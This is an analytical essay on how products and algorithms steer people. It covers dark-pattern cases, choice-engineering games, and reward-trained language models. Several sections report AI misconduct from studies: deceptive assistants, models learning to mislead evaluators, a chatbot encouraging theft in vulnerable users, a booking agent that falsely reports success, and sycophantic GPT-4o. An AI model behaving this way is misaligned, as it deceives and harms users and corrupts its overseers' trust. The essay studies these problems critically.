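The best-known evidence that beginners can make engagement products without rare expertise comes from B. J. Fogg's Stanford course in the autumn of 2007. In *The Class That Built Apps, and Fortunes*, a New York Times article from 2011, Miguel Helft reported that 75 students, working in teams of three, made Facebook applications that attracted 16 million users in ten weeks and earned about $1 million from advertising during the term. One successful application let people send "hotness" points to their friends.

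The students learned craft and measurement together, but their timing was also very lucky. Facebook had opened its site to outside developers only that May, so there were few rivals, and an application could spread through invitations between users. Facebook later restricted these invitations because people found them annoying. The students were also at Stanford, and many could program.

The total of 16 million averages 640,000 users per team, but a few hits can produce that average even if most teams attract very few users. The course shows that novices can learn to get a first click within weeks when a platform supplies the audience, but it is much weaker evidence that they can learn to build habits in users.

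### How much of the success is due to bias

Court papers are a biased sample of what companies know, because lawyers search huge numbers of internal messages for the ones that sound worst. MLex's *US FTC files trial brief in 'dark patterns' case against Amazon* (2025) records that employees called accidental enrolment an "unspoken cancer". Lawyers in the case also found an executive who referred to Jeff Bezos as the "chief dark arts officer". Readers can't tell from such phrases how many people a page misled. Memoirs and interviews have a similar bias, because a repentant designer has a better story to tell if the design was irresistible.

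Some of the evidence is less vulnerable to this. The wording of a button, the number of pages and the date a company reversed a change don't depend on how angry the employees were. But regulators and plaintiffs also choose which companies to pursue, and they choose successful ones, so the evidence leaves out apps that had an endless feed but no users. To learn how much the feed contributes to a product's success, a researcher would need to compare otherwise similar products with and without it.

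Usefulness is an obvious rival explanation. Prime members get their parcels quickly. Teenagers use Snapchat partly because their friends do, and that would keep them there even if the app looked dull. A large firm can also put a mediocre product in front of more people than a small firm can reach with an excellent one.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to estimate how much smartphone use people would themselves prefer to avoid. They studied about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their use, and focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for themselves, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid them to set limits, and people without a self-control problem would have little reason to do so, since they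 could stop when they had had enough.

In a separate random assignment, the researchers paid some participants to use the apps less for about three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and stayed below the control group's after the payments ended, as expected if using the apps now makes people want to use them more later. The researchers used these responses and participants' predictions of their own use to model how much time people would spend on the apps if they acted on their longer-term preferences. They concluded that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

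On that estimate, 31% of the time spent would disappear if people did what they had wanted to do beforehand. Usefulness, friends and reach therefore explain most of the time spent, at least among adults who volunteer for such a study. But 31% is a large share for a business whose advertising revenue depends on that time.

The estimate does not measure the designers' contribution. Some of the 31 minutes would be wasted even on a site with no autoplay or notifications, just as people stay up too late with novels. On the other hand, the model counts a teenager's daily message to preserve a Snapstreak as time well spent if the teenager would have chosen it in advance, even though a designer invented the reason for sending it. The figure is also an average, which reveals little about the heaviest users or about a nine-year-old. It does rule out the claims that exploited weakness explains nearly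 all or almost none of social media's success.

### Intent and effect in law

If a designer can exploit a bias without understanding it, a law that punishes only deliberate exploitation will miss many cases. American law handles this in several ways. For example, Amazon lost before trial on a point about the order of two steps on a page, so Judge Chun did not need to know what anyone at Amazon had intended or how many customers had misunderstood.

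The executives' state of mind mattered. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) reproduces passages of the ruling that consider whether they had authority over the pages and whether they knew of the problems or were recklessly indifferent to them. The Los Angeles jury made a similar distinction. Negligence, which requires no wish to harm, was enough for the first $3 million, but the second $3 million required a finding of malice, oppression or fraud.

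Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans using AI systems to apply subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A parallel ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

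The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, while "or the effect" removes that requirement. The Act's preamble partly resolves this conflict by stating that a provider need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines go further and include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, although a provider that took proper precautions may escape liability for incidental manipulation. The ban is still narrow. It would not cover Amazon's cancellation pages unless an AI system ran them, and a single unwanted charge of $14.99 is probably not significant harm.

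A test based on effects is hard to apply because the company usually holds the only data on how its pages affect people. A test based on knowledge can favor companies that don't study those effects. Much of the evidence against Amazon came from employees who had studied accidental sign-ups in order to prevent them. A competitor that counted only its sign-ups, and never asked customers whether they had meant to join, could have misled just as many people and left far less evidence for a regulator.

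## Algorithms that learn to steer simple choices

Court papers about Amazon or Meta can't show how much insight, data and reach each contributed, because a company uses all three together. A laboratory game separates them better, because designers with different methods have tried to steer its players under the same rules. Some relied on psychological principles and others on mathematical models of choice. In one case, a program found its own tactics by trial and error.

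Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced the game as an open competition for researchers. Choice architecture is the established name for influencing choices through general principles, such as the power of first impressions. They proposed the name choice engineering for influencing choices with a quantitative model, which can predict a person's next choice from how strongly each influence acts. They wanted to know which approach works better.

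### One hundred choices

A player chooses between two options 100 times, learning after each choice whether it won a cent but not what the other option would have paid. The designer tries to get players to choose one option, the target, as often as possible, and controls only when the rewards occur. Each option must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, and on any given trial both options, one or neither may carry one. A player with no preference would choose the target half the time.

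A shorter game, with 12 trials and three rewards on each side, shows how timing alone can create a preference. Suppose players stay on one side until they go two trials in a row without a reward, then switch. The designer wants them to choose the left side, and places its rewards on trials 2, 4 and 6 and the right side's on trials 3, 5 and 7.

A player who starts on the left wins on trials 2, 4 and 6 and doesn't lose twice in a row until trial 8. This player misses the rewards on the right because each comes just after a win, when the player stays on the left. The player tries the right on trials 9 and 10, finds nothing and goes back, choosing the left ten times out of 12. A player who starts on the right loses twice, moves left on trial 3, wins on trials 4 and 6, and chooses the left eight times out of 12. The players apply the same rule to both sides, and each side has three rewards, but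 75% of the two players' choices go to the left. Someone who alternated sides, starting on the right, would have won all six rewards.

Real people don't follow such a tidy rule, so a choice engineer needs a better model of them. Q-learning is a standard one. The simulated player keeps an estimate of what each option pays and, after each choice, moves the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards the result:

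new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 after no reward. The player usually, but not always, chooses the option with the higher estimate. Only the chosen option's estimate changes, so an option that gives no reward early on may keep a low estimate for a long time because the player rarely tries it.

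There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards, far too many to test on people. A computer can instead search for a good schedule by trying candidates on simulated players. Dan and Loewenstein did this with a Q-learning player. A schedule based on first impressions, with all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end, drew 55% of choices to the target. The schedule they optimised for Q-learning drew 64%, and a program that chose each reward in response to the player's earlier choices drew 70%.

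These gains depended on having the right model of the player. A schedule optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, drew only 53% of the Q-learning player's choices, and a reactive program built on CATIE drew 52%. Both did worse than a rule of thumb. All the figures come from simulations, so they don't show which model describes people.

### Who won the competition

The competition had a static track, for schedules fixed in advance, and a dynamic track, for programs that reacted to each player. The organisers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned more players to the entries that were doing well, much as bandit algorithms shift traffic during a test.

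*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that choice engineering was the most successful method. Technion UK (2025) reports that the study had over 3,000 participants and that CATIE beat both Q-learning and schedules based on intuition.

CATIE combines four tendencies that give the model its name: Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. The contingent average is what an option has paid on earlier occasions when recent results looked the same. If the left side has just failed and then paid, for example, the player recalls what happened the other times it failed and then paid. Trend means following results that seem to be getting better or worse, inertia means repeating the last choice, and exploration means trying an option to see what it does. These are familiar ideas in psychology, but the model gives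 each tendency a strength, so a computer can try out schedules on simulated players.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* gives an apparently contradictory account of the same competition. In it, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report that a program called RaCaS, short for Regularity as Carrot and Stick, beat every other entry by drawing 69.8% of choices to the target. Of the competition's 3,521 players, 262 faced one of two nearly identical versions of RaCaS, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%. RaCaS is based on a simple idea about regularity and contains no mathematical model of choice.

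Both accounts can be true if they refer to different tracks. Dan and Loewenstein had said they would judge the tracks separately, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention a 2023 preprint in which the organisers described the static track. The organisers' conclusion favouring quantitative models therefore probably applies to fixed schedules, while RaCaS won among the programs that could react.

The static result was also close. In *Behind RaCaS*, one of the program's designers recalls that their best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, drew roughly 64% of choices and was not significantly different from the static winner. The winner must have drawn about 65%, judging by RaCaS's lead over it of about five percentage points, reported by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues. The quantitative model may therefore have added about one point over good intuition. Reacting to the player may have added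 more, but RaCaS also introduced a new idea, which could account for some of the five points. A reactive program built on CATIE might have done better still.

### A pattern as bait

RaCaS starts by rewarding every second click on the target. From trial 12 it rewards every third click, then every fourth and, in the middle of the game, every fifth, before making rewards more frequent again towards the end. The sequence pauses if the player tries the other option and resumes only once the player is choosing the target consistently again. After ten clicks in a row without a reward, RaCaS returns to an easier version.

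The program also has to assign 25 rewards to the other option. It places them on trials where the target also carries a reward, since a player who has worked out the pattern will almost certainly choose the target and miss the other reward. It puts any remaining rewards at the end.

The designers, doctoral students in computational neuroscience, got the idea by watching people. *Behind RaCaS* describes how they had colleagues play their fixed schedules in the lab, and the players kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers concluded that people enjoy feeling that they understand a pattern, so they built a program around that idea and refined it with further informal tests. The method required observant designers and willing colleagues, but no formal theory.

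The program's success doesn't prove their explanation, because RaCaS also made the target look more profitable by hiding the other option's rewards. On average, about three-quarters of the rewards a player found came from the target, and the other option paid less often per try. People who cared only about money and learned from their own results would also have come to prefer the target. To isolate the appeal of regularity, an experiment would have to compare RaCaS with a version that hid the same rewards but paid out on the target at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

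They also argue that the usual learning models can't explain why regularity attracts people. That may be true of Q-learning, which would treat a side that pays on every second click much like one that pays at random half the time. But a player who uses contingent averages can learn that a win follows a loss, and keep clicking. The intuition behind RaCaS may therefore overlap with part of the model that won the static track.

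Intermittent rewards alone don't guarantee persistence. In experiments reported in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, intermittent rewards increased the rewarded behaviour overall when the alternative was relatively unattractive and reduced it when the alternative was attractive. This fits the design of RaCaS, which spaces out the target option's rewards only while making the alternative look poor.

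Under RaCaS, players won about 25 rewards each, which is what random clicking would have earned. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, so falling for the pattern typically cost players only about three cents.

### A program that finds its own tactics

RaCaS depended on its designers' hunch about what people like. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a program that did not need one, described in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS). They used the same game, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side, and worked in three steps.

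1. They trained a small neural network to imitate people. Its data were the choices of 484 people who had played the game under schedules that weren't trying to outwit them. After each choice and result, the network updated a short internal summary of the game so far and used it to predict the next choice.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. On each trial it decided whether to place a reward on the left, the right, both or neither, and it scored a point whenever the imitation player chose the target. The researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings and kept the version that did best in simulation.
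3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people from Mechanical Turk. The imitation player no longer made any choices, but followed each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary.

The new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the imitation player. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of people may have differed. The adversary may also have learned to exploit quirks of the imitation player that people don't share, much as the language model at Meta learned to write emails that one ranking model scored highly but another did not.

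The adversary matched RaCaS, at 70% and 69.8%, although it was given no information about patterns, habits or first impressions. The studies used different groups of players, so they can't show which method is slightly better. But they suggest that in this game, a program trained on records of about 48,000 choices can replace a good psychological idea.

The adversary needed very little computing by current standards. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan report in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that the imitation network had ten units. Going by the layers they describe, the two networks together had around 20,000 adjustable values, compared with billions in a language model. But the adversary needed hundreds of thousands of training steps. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unfeasible to get that much practice from real people, so they used the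 imitation player instead.

The researchers watched the adversary play against the imitation player to see how it worked. In one game, it began by repeatedly rewarding the target option. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary "burned" rewards, as the researchers call it, by placing them on the other option, where they would go unnoticed. It then rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and hardly changed the player's choices. When the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

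In another game, the player tended to alternate. After trying the other option and finding nothing, the player was likely to return to the target on the next trial, and on that trial the adversary placed a reward on the option the player had just left. This is close to the trick in the 12-trial example, but the adversary learned it by itself. It also shows a simple kind of individual modelling. The adversary's summary of a player contained just enough about recent choices and results to predict the next click, and nothing about personality or wishes.

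### The wrong player

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against simulated Q-learning players, then had each of the two adversaries play the other's opponents. The table shows the share of choices that went to the target. All four results come from games against simulated players.

| Adversary trained to steer | Tested on imitation Q-learners | Tested on imitation people |
|---|---|---|
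| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its advantage over the 50% baseline against the other kind of player. Against Q-learners, a few early rewards on the target were enough to keep a player choosing it for the first half of the game, as long as the other option gave none. The adversary then used up most of the other option's rewards near the end and rewarded the target more often to compensate. Against people, the adversary had to be more responsive.

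The result of the swap agrees with Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, in which a schedule designed for one model failed on another. In these studies, skill at steering consisted of knowledge about a particular kind of player, and it carried over poorly to others. A company that trained such a program on its American customers would have to check whether it also worked on customers elsewhere, or on the same customers a few years later.

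A more recent study, *Attractor Inversion* by George, Iyer and colleagues (listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), examined which reactions an adversary changes. The researchers fitted networks with four hidden units to people's choices. Networks this small let researchers see where the preference would settle if the same choice and result kept repeating. In a two-option game, the adversary significantly shifted this resting point only for unrewarded choices. For one option, it moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, equivalent to a probability rising from 44% to 75%.

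That fits the tactics Dezfouli and colleagues observed, because an adversary that rewards people intermittently depends on them continuing after a missed reward. A larger network steered choices in the same way but did not show which reactions had changed.

George and colleagues also found that people's starting points predicted how far the adversary could shift them, with a correlation of −0.60. They propose using this relationship to detect manipulation before it affects behaviour. But the correlation may be less informative than it looks. If they measured susceptibility as the change from the same starting point, people with unusually low starting values would tend to show larger rises even if the adversary affected everyone equally, because extreme measurements are partly noise.

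### Errors and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues applied their method to two other tasks. In the first, people had to press the space bar when they saw one kind of shape and not press it when they saw another. The no-press shape appeared in only 10% of the 350 trials, so people got used to pressing. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. People averaged 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order and 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of about 23%.

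This adversary received no information about the person playing, so it resembled a fixed design that every user sees. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people had become careless, but didn't bunch them together, which would have made people careful again. The program was small enough to run in the participant's web browser. The effect is modest, and part of it could come from differences between the two groups, which the researchers recruited at different times.

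The second task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money, worth a cent each, and could send some to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The program played the partner. It learned from a model that imitated 232 people who had played with partners that returned random amounts.

One version of the program tried to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If a person sent very little at first, it might return up to 75%. For example, if someone sent 4 units, these would become 12 and the person would get 9 back, a profit of 5 that encouraged a larger investment next time. This strategy of building trust and then exploiting it emerged without anyone programming it, because larger investments later in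 the game earned the program more money.

The other version tried to make both sides' total earnings equal, and it too worked as intended. If someone sent 10 units, it returned about a third of the resulting 30, which left each side with roughly 20. The same method can produce a fair partner or an exploitative one, depending on the goal its designers choose. The exploitative partner relied on people's tendency to trust a partner who has paid so far, which is hard to call a bias because it is usually sensible. People went wrong because this partner's early behaviour was a bad guide to its later behaviour.

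### An assistant that learns when to lie

Those games each paired one person with one program. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, instead had teams of three students answer trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. In each of 25 rounds, the students gave their own answers, saw the assistant's, discussed them, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those who were right. The assistant was honest for the first ten rounds, with 75% accuracy, and could choose whether to lie in the last 15.

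A lie could make the team lose points, but it could also reduce trust in the assistant, making later lies less effective. The assistant needed a model of trust to weigh these effects. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student with the best record so far, provided that student was wrong in that round.

Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. One was a formula from research on trust in robots, which treats trust as a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ and 1 + *w*_f*n*_f, where *n*ₛ and *n*_f count the assistant's right and wrong answers and the weights *w* set how much each kind matters. If a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 2, average trust after six right answers and two wrong ones is 7/12, or 58%, and another wrong answer would reduce it to 50%. The other model was a small neural network trained on how teams had actually divided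 their points. Its inputs were the round number, who had been right, and everyone's average performance over the last five rounds.

The assistant with the neural network lowered teams' scores more than the one with the formula (p < 0.05). The 13 teams that had the neural network scored significantly lower after it began to attack (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that had the formula also scored lower, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Students came to distrust the assistant only after it had lowered their scores.

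This result does not show that data beat theory, because the formula was a weak baseline. It predicted the division of points less accurately than assuming equal shares for everyone. The two assistants also pursued slightly different goals, and the one with the formula planned through to the end of the game while the other looked five rounds ahead. In the choice competition, by contrast, a model based on psychological research apparently won the static track. Both results are consistent with the simpler view that steering improves as the model becomes more accurate, whether it comes from theory or from data.

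The experiment also lacked an important control, because all 25 teams had a deceptive assistant in the last 15 rounds. Musaffar and colleagues had to use the first ten rounds to estimate how the teams would have done with an honest one. No team had an assistant that gave wrong answers at random either, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the timing of the wrong answers and how much from the wrong answers alone.

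### From games to products

The reward game resembles some real situations quite closely. Dan and Loewenstein's example is a seminar organiser who knows which guest speakers will be interesting and must decide how to spread them over the term to keep attendance up. Timing posts in a social feed is a similar problem if the user would really enjoy only a limited number of them.

But the feed controls only one of the user's options. In the laboratory, the designer sets the rewards for both options, and the most effective tactics depend on this control. RaCaS and the adversary both placed rewards where players were unlikely to find them, but an app can't choose when a friend calls or a book gets exciting. A company has comparable control only when both options are inside its own product, as when a shop decides how prominently to display its own brand and a competitor's.

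The two options in the game are also identical apart from the timing of their rewards, and players start with no reason to prefer either. In most real choices, the same influence would have to compete with habits, prices, needs and other people's advice. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of *d* = 1.16 for RaCaS, and cite a meta-analysis that put the average nudge at *d* = 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. The simplicity of the game may explain part of this gap, because *d* measures an effect relative to the variation between people, and tasks with few other influences tend to produce larger values.

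The stakes were also tiny. With a cent at risk per click, people have little reason to think hard or to try the other option for a few trials. Larger rewards might make them more careful, although real losses don't always make heavy gamblers careful. None of these experiments varied the stakes.

Other features of the game make steering harder than it is in business. A company doesn't have to put equal rewards on the option it wants people to avoid. It may have records of millions of choices instead of 48,400, and it can retrain its program as customers change. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they chose many of their program's settings arbitrarily, so a tuned version might steer people more strongly.

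Trivia teams are a less convincing model of real work. The lying assistant needed to know the right answer in every round, and the students learned it immediately afterwards. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, where feedback is often late or ambiguous. Slow feedback would make it harder for the program to learn, but also harder for people to notice the lies. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

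The games were also short, and the researchers measured choices only while the program was controlling the rewards. A player who chose the target 70% of the time may have stopped preferring it as soon as the rewards stopped. Few of the gym programmes, for example, had a measurable effect after they ended. To test whether a learned reward schedule can create a habit, researchers would have to let people leave whenever they liked and see who came back the following week.

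## Language models trained on approval, sales and clicks

The adversary in the reward game could only decide where to place a cent, but a language model chooses words, so training it by trial and reward can change what it tells people. Companies already collect suitable feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users and records of whether people click on an advertisement or scroll past it. This feedback shows whether a text pleased someone or prompted them to act, but not whether it was true or good for them.

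Developers can use approval, sales and clicks as feedback in post-training, which trains a language model towards a particular behaviour after it has learned from general text. Some researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade people about politics, but a model can also learn to exploit people without anyone intending it. If misleading replies win slightly more approval than honest ones, training on approval will make misleading replies more common.

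### How a preference becomes a habit

In rejection fine-tuning, one of the simplest methods, the model writes several replies to the same request and an audience picks one. The developer discards the others and trains the model on the winner. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used this method to train models to sell products, win votes and attract likes. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

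L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

The source material, such as a product description, is *a*, and m_y is the message the audience preferred. π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that the model, with adjustable values θ, would write that message from that material, and E is the average over the training examples. The logarithm of a probability is negative and rises towards zero as the probability rises, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred messages. Similar messages also become more likely, because the model uses the same adjustable values to write all of them. The formula has no term for accuracy or for why the audience preferred a message.

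Suppose 10% of a model's sales pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. When the model writes two pitches, both contain an invention 1% of the time and exactly one does 18% of the time. Inventions then appear in 1% + 0.6 × 18%, or 11.8%, of the winning pitches. If each round of training reproduces the winners' mix exactly and the audience's preference stays at 60%, ten rounds will raise the rate from 10% to about 43%, even though nobody asks for inventions.

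### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have about 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

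Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 personas, some of them film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two messages, commented on them and chose one. In a second training method, called text feedback, the model being trained also learned to predict the personas' comments.

The researchers then tested each trained model against its untrained version, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. In sales, Llama won 56.3% of contests after rejection fine-tuning, while Qwen hardly improved, at 50.1%. Across both models and both training methods, win rates ranged from 52.4% to 54.9% in elections and from 52.4% to 57.5% on social media.

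GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for five kinds of undesirable content. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| Task and content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
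| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
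| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The relative figures make small changes look large. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which chance could easily produce. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so training on likes does not always increase it.

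The paper's summary also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise came from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain with Qwen's side effects. The gains are percentage-point increases in how often a text was chosen over another, so the sales figure doesn't show that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

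The label "disinformation" is also broader than the test behind it, which flags any number that is not in the source. In one example, the trained model wrote that 80 people had died in a bombing, when the article reported at least 78 deaths. That is an error, but the test would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false statement without a number. The populism test checks for charged phrases such as "take back", which may be divisive without being deceptive.

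The side effects also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Side effects increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original personas, but in only 13 with the new ones. On average, populism and misrepresentation still rose, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

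To test whether the gains carried over to people, the researchers showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained Llama's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from simulated customers. The reported p-value of 0.00016 understates the uncertainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and the test covered only 49 products.

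This check shows that training made the descriptions more appealing to people, but not that people preferred false ones. Misrepresentation rose by only 0.32 percentage points in that version of Llama. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned an even chance of winning into a certain win, that would explain only 0.16 points of a gain of about six. Unless the test missed most of the deception, nearly all of the gain came from something else, such as livelier writing.

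### Convincing people of wrong answers

Approval is a more dangerous training signal when people can't easily check an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model, which costs much less than paying people to judge every answer. If people tend to approve of confident mistakes, the reward model will probably learn to give those mistakes high scores.

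Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were right.

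For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own questions. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests of a program, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

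Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved of wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
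|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 pp | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 pp | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | 14.3 pp | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, but the evaluators' total error rate rose in all three cases, from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming. They had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although they spent about as much time on each answer as before, or slightly more. This suggests that the models had not just learned to write more clearly, which would have made right and wrong answers alike more convincing.

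The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might cite irrelevant evidence or start by defending the other option. After training, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for one side. The trained model also wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some faulty programs passed all of these tests, which the model had never seen.

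Wen and colleagues also trained versions that were rewarded only for correct answers. These versions answered correctly more often and misled people much less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

The evaluators had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for most people to read in that time. With more time, they would presumably have caught more of the mistakes. But people who ask a chatbot about a long document usually want to avoid reading it, so the time limit may be fairly realistic.

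### Singling out vulnerable users

When a company trains a model on its own users' ratings, the model can also exploit what a conversation reveals about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeated their main experiments on three Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and again found large increases in harmful behaviour.

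The researchers built four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. In the second, users asked an assistant to book a flight or a table, but the booking system failed and the users couldn't see that it had. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth they asked political questions. A language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers took the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and trained the model that wrote the replies on both.

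Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had received safety training. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to give in to their urges. In one case, when a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking about taking medicine from work to sell, the chatbot praised the plan and suggested how to avoid notice. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

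In these first runs, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of the therapy users vulnerable. The chatbot could read notes that described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

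An example with invented ratings shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating from 5 to 9 but lowers anyone else's from 8 to 2. A model that treats everyone alike gets a higher average rating by encouraging people only if more than 60% of them are vulnerable. A model that can tell the groups apart can raise its average by encouraging only the vulnerable users, however few there are, provided that training includes enough of them for it to learn the difference.

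The clue can be unrelated to psychology. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another follow-up, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

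Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Safety examples did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes, but the assistant began to discourage people from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel. Training still rewarded it for hiding the error, and the filter often missed this subtler way of earning the reward.

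### Approval and clicks in real products

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. In May, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

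OpenAI's usual evaluations had looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery before release. The A/B test offered little protection against flattery because, like the new reward signal, it measured what users liked. The update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

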